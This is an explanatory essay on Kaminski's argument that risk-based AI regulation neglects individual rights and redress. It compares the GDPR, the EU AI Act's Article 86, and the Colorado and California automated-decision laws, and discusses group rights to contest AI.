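Kaminski looks at one death in two ways to show what the word "risk" changes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, had been streaming a video on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. If we treat the death as an individual harm, the case is about Vasquez's negligence. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

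If we treat the case as one about risk, it is mostly about Uber. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, although people who watch a reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention. It had also overridden Volvo's automatic braking, which would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 tests by Volvo. The car alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. A regulator can learn far more from this account about how to prevent the next death, and Kaminski thinks it is in many ways the more accurate one.

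Regulating AI harms as risks brings assumptions with it. Analysts commonly define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss, an idea that developed alongside insurance. They therefore look to the future, add up losses across a population, and give most weight to what they can count. They also assume that some harm is acceptable for the sake of a benefit, because people take risks to gain something, whereas they try to avoid dangers. Officials who discuss pedestrian deaths as a risk of self-driving cars have tacitly accepted that the cars will be on the road and that some people will die.

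That may be a good trade-off, since human drivers kill more than 38,000 people a year in the United States. Kaminski objects that lawmakers can make it without noticing, because "risk" sounds like a neutral description. When they borrow risk regulation from fields such as environmental law, they also take on its policy baggage.

### Repairing a system that perhaps nobody should use

One problem with regulating AI harms as risks is what the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionism", the habit of trying to fix a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. In *The Developing Law of AI*, a shorter paper for Lawfare, Kaminski (2023) gives the example of facial recognition. Researchers found that some systems were notably bad at identifying Black women. A regulator could require developers to correct this, and the police would then have a tool that could track everyone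 accurately through public spaces. The correction would make the tool more useful for tracking people without settling whether the police should have that power.

Accurate predictions can mislead in another way. Suppose developers train software to predict reoffending on records from years when the police jailed people for minor marijuana offences. The software may become very good at predicting who would have been caught under that policy, but a judge who relied on its predictions would let the old policy influence sentencing.

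Companies do sometimes abandon a system. Amazon built a recruitment tool in 2014, discovered the next year that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and decided not to use it. Risk regulation can also be much stricter than it has been for AI. American regulators keep medicines off the market until the manufacturer has shown them to be safe and effective. Techno-correctionism is therefore a tendency of the lighter risk regulation that lawmakers have chosen for AI, and they could correct it with bans or licences.

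### What regulators can't count, and what they shouldn't settle by counting

An agency assessing facial recognition can count how often the software misidentifies people, but it has no comparable measure of how much constant surveillance deters people from protesting. It will therefore probably focus on the errors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into this problem while drafting its guidance on AI risk. An early draft separated technical characteristics such as accuracy, which developers can test, from "socio-technical" ones such as privacy, which "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". The draft AI Act nevertheless told companies to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds". Kaminski asks how anyone would test for harm to dignity or autonomy this way.

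Regulators may also leave out a danger because they don't know how likely it is. In the Lawfare paper, Kaminski describes officials who knew they could not be sure that solid nuclear waste would stay in an underground repository, but treated the risk of escape as zero. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water.

Even when regulators have numbers, those numbers may include an unstated value judgement. Wendy Wagner, who studies environmental law, calls this the "science charade". For example, officials deciding how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat used a factor of 100 to convert results from animals to humans. The figure looked scientific, but it was partly a decision about how cautious to be.

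"Fairness" in AI raises the same difficulty. Some lawyers think equality means treating everyone the same, so a hiring tool should ignore an applicant's race. Others think identical treatment can preserve existing disadvantage, so the developer may need to take race into account. A developer can test a tool against either idea but can't determine by testing which is right. The draft AI Act left much of this choice to private standards bodies, and the GDPR leaves a good deal of it to companies. Voters are unlikely to notice a decision about equality inside a technical standard, and a company may well choose the definition that suits it.

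### The hundred applicants who remain

Risk regulation also tends to offer nothing to the people it fails to protect. In a hypothetical example that is not Kaminski's, a company uses AI to screen 10,000 job applicants and rejects 200 whom it should have interviewed. The company finds the problem through an impact assessment, and its developers improve the tool. The improved tool wrongly rejects 100 of the next 10,000 applicants.

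According to the assessment, the error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, which is a real success. A hundred people who would otherwise have missed out on an interview now get one, without having to complain or even know that anything was wrong. A right to contest would probably not have helped so many people so easily.

The other hundred get the same rejection email as everybody else. Nobody tells them that software made the decision, reviews their applications or compensates them. The average also may not show who they are. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American job discrimination law, warned about game-based recruitment tests that blind applicants cannot play. If ten blind people applied and the tool rejected them all, they would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. The company could test for this separately, but only if somebody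 thought to do it.

Compensation would make up for some of these people's losses and give the company a financial reason to keep improving. Risk regulation could provide compensation without lawsuits. Kaminski cites a proposal for driverless cars modelled on the American scheme for children injured by vaccines.

Lawsuits also supply information. Lawyers who expect to be paid if they win have a reason to look for documents that a regulator missed, and the results of cases can inform later rules. Wagner has described class actions in which this happened and public anger then pushed regulators to act. Without this feedback, rules can go out of date. Regulators can instead revise them by consulting companies regularly, but this gives companies more chances to shape the rules in their own favour.

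Government investigations can also produce such information. In the Uber case, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the crash and criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". A regulator with the staff and powers to investigate can do much of what Kaminski wants from litigation. But few AI regulators would investigate one wrongly rejected job application as thoroughly as a death.

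### Why American lawsuits seldom fill the gap

None of the AI laws and proposals Kaminski studied takes away anyone's existing right to sue, although regulation sometimes does. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices had displaced an injured patient's state-law claims.

But a right to sue helps little without a suitable claim. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury, works best when the injury is physical, so it may well help a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. A wrongly rejected job applicant has no physical injury and may not know that software was involved. If the software screened him out because of a disability, he may have a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act. If it simply made a mistake, he probably has no claim, because American law does not generally require employers to choose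 the best candidate. For privacy harms, Kaminski notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law and that it is difficult to prove what caused many small losses.

A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court made this harder to show. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let people sue for damages if the agency had sent the false alert to a business. People whose alerts had stayed in the agency's files could not, even though Congress had given them a right to reasonable care over the accuracy of their records. The Court held that a risk of future harm was not enough, and that an injury must resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised.

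This leaves some people without legal recourse. Lawmakers turn to risk regulation partly because many AI harms have not happened yet, and federal courts may reject a claim for damages for the same reason. The hundred job applicants have already lost their interviews, so courts are less likely to reject their claims on that ground. But they would have difficulty finding out what happened and identifying a law that the company broke.

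### Five regimes and four models

Kaminski compared the GDPR with four other regimes, as they stood in 2023. Two were American bills that had not passed, and the AI Act was still a draft.

| Regime | Main risks | How it controls them | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Harm to fundamental rights | Repeated impact assessments, which companies need not publish; regulators can inspect | Yes |
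| Draft AI Act | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Some bans; assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards | No |
| NIST framework | A wide range, from bias to environmental damage | Voluntary risk management inside the company | No |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (federal bill) | Any likely material negative impact on consumers | Company assessments, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No, but companies must report whether they offer one |
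| Washington State bill (government agencies only) | Mainly discrimination | Some bans; public comment and official approval before use | Yes |

All five rely on some form of impact assessment, and none sets up a full licensing system. The draft AI Act was stricter about safety than about rights. An AI component in a product already subject to safety inspection needed approval from an outside body, while providers of systems that mainly threatened fundamental rights could usually do their own assessments. The European Commission reasoned that outside inspection already existed for products, and that internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards suited an early stage of regulation. This is understandable administratively, but odd for a law meant to protect fundamental rights.

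Kaminski also distinguishes four models of risk regulation, which would produce quite different assessments of the same hiring tool. Under the quantitative model, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, the company would put a figure on the harm of a lost interview and weigh it against the savings from automation. Under the democratic model, based on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the company would publish its assessment before using the tool so that the public could object.

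A third model comes from Britain's Hampton Report of 2005, which advised regulators to focus inspections where risks were greatest. A regulator might class hiring tools as high-risk and check them more often, much as the draft AI Act did. The last model is enterprise risk management, in which a company looks for risks as part of running its business and keeps the results to itself. NIST's framework follows this model.

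Many arguments about impact assessments come from confusing these models. Campaigners often ask for something like the public environmental version, and lawmakers give them the corporate one. One argument for the corporate version is that employees may write more frankly about a tool's faults if outsiders will not read the assessment. Another is that a company can repeat an internal review whenever the tool changes, whereas continuous public consultation would be extremely expensive. The Algorithmic Accountability Act offered a compromise in which companies would keep their full assessments private, but the FTC would publish an annual report and a database of selected information. Kaminski remains sceptical of assessments that no outsider can check.

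Public assessments also have limits. The environmental version requires an organisation to disclose the likely damage but does not stop it from going ahead. Applied to a hiring tool, it would give a rejected applicant a say about the tool in general but no answer about his own application.

### Can risk regulation protect rights?

Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Data* (2022) that risk regulation can and should protect human rights. He wants regulators to work from established human rights rather than the looser ethical principles that much of the AI field has preferred. This partly answers the complaint about measurement, because courts have spent decades deciding when an interference with privacy or equality is justified. An assessor could ask whether a hiring tool treats disabled people worse and whether the employer has a good enough reason, without having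 to quantify dignity.

Kaminski accepts that risk regulation can be qualitative, and that human rights assessments are in some ways a good model because they deal with harms that are contested and hard to count. Her objection about measurement therefore applies mainly to poor assessments. Her objection about redress is harder to answer, because even an excellent assessment describes what the tool may do to applicants in general, and someone still has to deal with an applicant the tool has wrongly rejected.

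Cuéllar and Huq (2022) raise a different challenge in *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They accept that rights are useful but think it is usually more productive to ask what policy an AI system carries out. They define a right as a claim that one person can enforce against another, whereas a change to an AI system affects many people at once. If our company lowers its cut-off to reject fewer qualified applicants, it will also interview more unqualified ones. If it has only a few interview places, each applicant it reinstates may take someone else's place. A court hearing one applicant's case is badly placed to weigh the effects on everyone else.

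Cuéllar and Huq's main example is MiDAS, software that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely accused 40,000 people. Lawyers successfully challenged it on due process grounds, but Cuéllar and Huq think the challenge missed what worried many people most, that the governor was using the system to cut back the welfare state.

Kaminski can agree with much of this. She too objects to techno-correctionism because technical repairs distract people from a political choice. Michigan also supports her case for rights. For years the agency had only 12 employees to resolve fraud allegations, and an enforceable right to prompt human review would have forced the state to hire more, which would have changed the policy too. Her answer is weaker where places are scarce. Compensation may then be a better remedy than reinstatement, since it takes nothing from another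 applicant.

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) go further and dispute that European AI law is really about rights. They describe the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act as "rhetorical cover" for managing systemic risks and keeping institutions stable, a concern they trace to Europe's long history of balancing power between states. They argue against the view, which they associate with the legal scholar Anu Bradford, that EU law puts rights first and that other democracies should therefore copy it. They do not claim that the American approach is better.

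Mei and Sag note that Kaminski had already described EU AI laws as essentially risk regulation, though she did not challenge the force of rights language. She can accept much of their account of the AI Act. For the GDPR, the drafters' motives matter less than what people can do with the law. CK, the Austrian customer refused a phone contract, obtained a ruling that she had a right to an explanation, and that right is no weaker if legislators created it to keep the peace between states. Kaminski also values individual rights partly as a means of overseeing companies, so their use as instruments does not count against her view.

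However, their scepticism somewhat weakens her case. If European law has no special moral authority, American lawmakers need evidence that the rights it grants would help people. *Regulating the Risks of AI* provides little such evidence, because its argument rests mostly on the failings of risk regulation in other fields.

### What Kaminski would add

Kaminski describes the article as largely "diagnostic". She suggests keeping risk regulation but using more of its existing tools, and also considering individual rights and liability.

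The Lawfare paper makes more specific proposals, including a ban on "snake-oil" systems that significantly affect people, such as hiring tools that claim to read an applicant's personality without any scientific basis. Regulators could license other systems for particular uses and withdraw the licence if harm emerged. They could also make companies plan for the worst case, or write standards in public instead of leaving companies to define harm. All of these are forms of risk regulation, which means much of Kaminski's criticism targets the light version that lawmakers have adopted.

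For individuals, she points to rights to explanation and contestation and to the role tort liability could play. Neither piece settles which AI errors should lead to compensation or whether the employer or the software's developer should pay. The hundred applicants would need answers to both questions before they could collect anything.

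## How far do European and American AI laws provide these rights?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave people affected by AI systems no individual rights. It set duties for companies and left enforcement to public authorities. Kaminski called this odd for a law meant to protect human rights. Our refused loan applicant could still have used the GDPR, but the proposal would have given him no further rights.

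The final Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, added two provisions for individuals. Article 85 lets anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account but doesn't have to decide each complainant's case. Article 86 gives people a right to explanation.

### What Article 86 adds to the GDPR

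Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision about them on the system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring and border control, except critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make further exceptions.

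Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to explanation does. The new right is therefore useful mainly for decisions that people make with the help of AI, because the GDPR's right concerns fully automated ones. If a loan officer looks at our applicant's score and then refuses him, Article 86 may give him a right to an explanation that the GDPR does not.

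Even this gap is smaller than it looks, because the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. AlgoSoc describes Article 86 as overshadowed by the GDPR.

Kaminski and Malgieri discuss Article 86 in a book chapter, *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026). Article 86 provides much less than Kaminski and Urban had recommended. Our applicant can't use it to make the bank reconsider, and the Act contains no separate right to contest the decision.

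### Can the deployer explain the system?

Simona Demková, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* that the right applies to only one of the two organisations that matter. The deployer must explain, but the provider that developed the system does not owe the affected person an explanation. Her example is an immigration officer who refuses someone permission to travel after a search in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system. The officer could probably satisfy Article 86 by replying that he ran the search and checked the result by hand, but he would not know whether the system had profiled the traveller in a discriminatory way.

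CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, would have faced the same problem. The GDPR let her question the credit agency that produced her score. Under Article 86, she would probably have had to ask the phone company, which may have known little more than that the score was bad.

Demková wants authorities and courts to interpret the Act so that deployers must get the missing information from providers. This interpretation is easier to defend when the deployer is a public authority, which already has a duty under EU law to give reasons for its decisions. A private deployer such as a bank has no such general duty, and its provider may refuse to help.

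BEUC is more hopeful, arguing that the Court's reading of "meaningful information" in CK's case should also govern Article 86, and asks the Commission to say so in guidelines. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. People could then take what they learned to a regulator under Article 85.

In support, BEUC quotes Kaminski's 2019 point that what people need to be told depends on the right it serves: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the Act, because the only right it gives people after an explanation is the right to complain. An explanation designed to support a complaint would tell our applicant whether the bank had tested its software and supervised it properly, but he mainly needs to know that another man's debt lowered his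 score. BEUC also interprets "main elements of the decision" very broadly when it expects deployers to disclose evidence of their own violations.

### Few people can use Article 86 yet

Both provisions have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated Act, gives this as the general starting date, and neither article is among the exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI, left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

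The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on those rules. The provisions that the omnibus postponed include those that classify systems as high-risk and the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system, so for now someone may have a right to an explanation without learning that they have a reason to ask for one.

The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new rules begin, unless a system's design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus moved this cut-off date. Read literally, the exemption excludes almost every system now in use from Article 86. A bank could buy a scoring model in 2027 and remain exempt as long as the design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly, since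 its apparent purpose is to spare companies from redesigning or recertifying products, and explaining a decision requires neither.

The omnibus slightly strengthened Article 85. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, may now act on complaints about the systems it supervises, which include those on the largest online platforms. Most other complaints go to national authorities, which member states had to designate by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in summer 2026 that several states still had not appointed all of theirs.

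The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, including a version of Article 22 that would let a company justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation, so Article 22 had not changed.

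### Colorado keeps the rights and drops the assessments

Colorado, where Kaminski teaches, passed a broad AI law in May 2024. Senate Bill 24-205 came close to the combination she recommends, though this comparison and those that follow are not her own. The Act required companies using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, carry out impact assessments, and tell people about the system beforehand. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a person whose appeal the company ignored could not sue under it.

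None of this took effect. Legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026, and the law then faced a federal lawsuit. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay it.

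The new law removes much of the risk regulation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that companies no longer have to conduct impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is also gone, though other discrimination laws still apply.

More of the individual rights remain in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A company must give notice that it uses automated technology in a decision, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an unfavourable outcome, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask what kinds of personal data the company used and where that data came from, correct factual errors, and request a human review.

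The law describes this review unusually well. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must understand the main factors behind the output without simply deferring to it. This procedure is close to ideal for our applicant, who needs to show that the debt belongs to someone else. The law also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision, if the software materially influenced it.

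But the company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A business that makes thousands of small decisions, such as the one about CK's €10 phone contract, could argue that reviewing them costs more than they are worth. The duty to describe the decision is also weaker than the old duty to state the principal reasons for it, although federal credit law separately requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. And a company can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so, whereas the Court of Justice requires a regulator or court to examine such claims.

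Colorado's law still gives individuals no new right to sue. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give companies 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. CK won her case because she could take it to court herself, whereas in Colorado she would have depended on the attorney general finding her complaint worth pursuing.

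Kaminski had criticised lawmakers for adopting risk regulation without individual rights. Colorado has now done nearly the reverse. This doesn't satisfy her argument either, because companies no longer have to look for bias that no single applicant could detect. They also won't have impact assessments from which to draw the layered explanations that Kaminski and Malgieri proposed. Developers must still tell companies that use their systems about training data and known limitations, so some of the information needed for such explanations will exist.

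### California and federal preemption

California has kept both risk assessment and individual rights. Its privacy agency finalised rules on automated decisions in September 2025, with compliance due from January 2027. Companies must assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the logic and the outcome. People can opt out unless an exception applies, for example because the company lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. However, the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A score that merely informs a loan officer's decision may therefore fall outside them, while Colorado's law would cover it.

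| Law | Notice | Explanation | Way to challenge | Can the person sue under it? | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, on request | Right to contest | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act | From December 2027 | Yes, where other EU law gives none | None | No, but can complain to an authority | For some deployers, from December 2027 |
| Colorado 2024 (never applied) | Yes | Principal reasons | Appeal, with human review if feasible | No | Yes |
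| Colorado 2026 | Yes | Description of the decision and the technology's role | Human review if commercially reasonable | No | No |
| California | Yes | Logic and outcome, on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | No | Yes |

Congress could override the state laws, and the Trump administration has pressed for federal preemption. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Lowenstein Sandler was still advising businesses on how to prepare for Colorado's new law after the state replaced its earlier one. But Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider the earlier law.

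### Harms to whole populations

Even a law that provides every right in the table might miss an important kind of harm. Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that companies value data about one person largely for what it reveals about others. Suppose thousands of customers let our bank analyse their spending, and the bank discovers that people who shop at a certain discount supermarket repay less often. It will then rate an applicant who shops there as a higher risk because of what strangers agreed to share. His file is accurate, so he has nothing to correct, and the strangers have no complaint. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide how companies may use such data, because individual rights cannot account for the interests of everyone with a stake in it.

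Kaminski and Malgieri accept much of this. They write that privacy law gave rights to individuals and let regulators represent society, which left out the groups in between. They find that lawmakers have begun to involve these groups. Oakland, California, created a privacy commission after residents protested against a plan for mass surveillance that included cameras in schools and public housing. In Seattle, city departments need the council's approval to acquire surveillance technology. A working group assesses each request, and at least five of its seven members must represent organisations that serve heavily surveilled communities or protect their rights.

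These bodies usually only give advice, and many are short of money. The European versions are weaker still. Regulators suggest in their guidelines that a simple survey can meet a company's GDPR duty to seek people's views. The AI Act encourages deployers to involve affected groups in impact assessments but doesn't require it, and California's November 2024 draft likewise provided only that companies "may" do so. Kaminski and Malgieri blame this weakness on an odd alliance between campaigners who want communities to have power over AI and managers who see consultation as a way to reduce risk. The managers' version has tended to prevail, so communities get a say in how a company uses a system but can seldom refuse it. In *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski adds that none of the laws she examined adequately provides the transparency and expertise that affected groups would need.

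Kaminski and Malgieri therefore want the law to treat these groups as rights-holders and to recognise several forms of a group right to contest AI. A group could challenge the output of a system already in use, and a successful challenge could change the system's design or end its use. People could also exercise their existing individual rights together, through established or new organisations.

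This answers part of Viljoen's objection. Shoppers at the discount supermarket could pool their refusals, pay for an expert and ask the bank to stop using the information for everyone, which no single applicant could achieve by contesting his score. EU law has offered something similar since July 2026, when consumer organisations became able to bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers collectively. But they have to show a breach, and most of the duties a bank might breach do not start until December 2027.

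It is less clear who would represent the shoppers. People whom software has grouped by where they buy food don't know they are a group, so they can't hold a meeting as residents of a neighbourhood under police surveillance can. Kaminski and Malgieri discuss how to choose representatives for police advisory boards, where Phoenix selects members by demographic group and San Francisco by district. Neither method would identify the shoppers. A consumer organisation could act for them, but only after somebody had discovered the pattern. This is another reason to keep impact assessments and let outsiders read them.

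Group rights also do not solve the problem Cuéllar and Huq raise, that a change made for some applicants affects others. If the bank stops using the supermarket data, it may rely more on how steady people's incomes are, and self-employed applicants who took no part in the challenge may be denied loans as a result. Kaminski and Malgieri call participation by affected groups necessary but not sufficient, so they do not offer group rights as a substitute for regulation.
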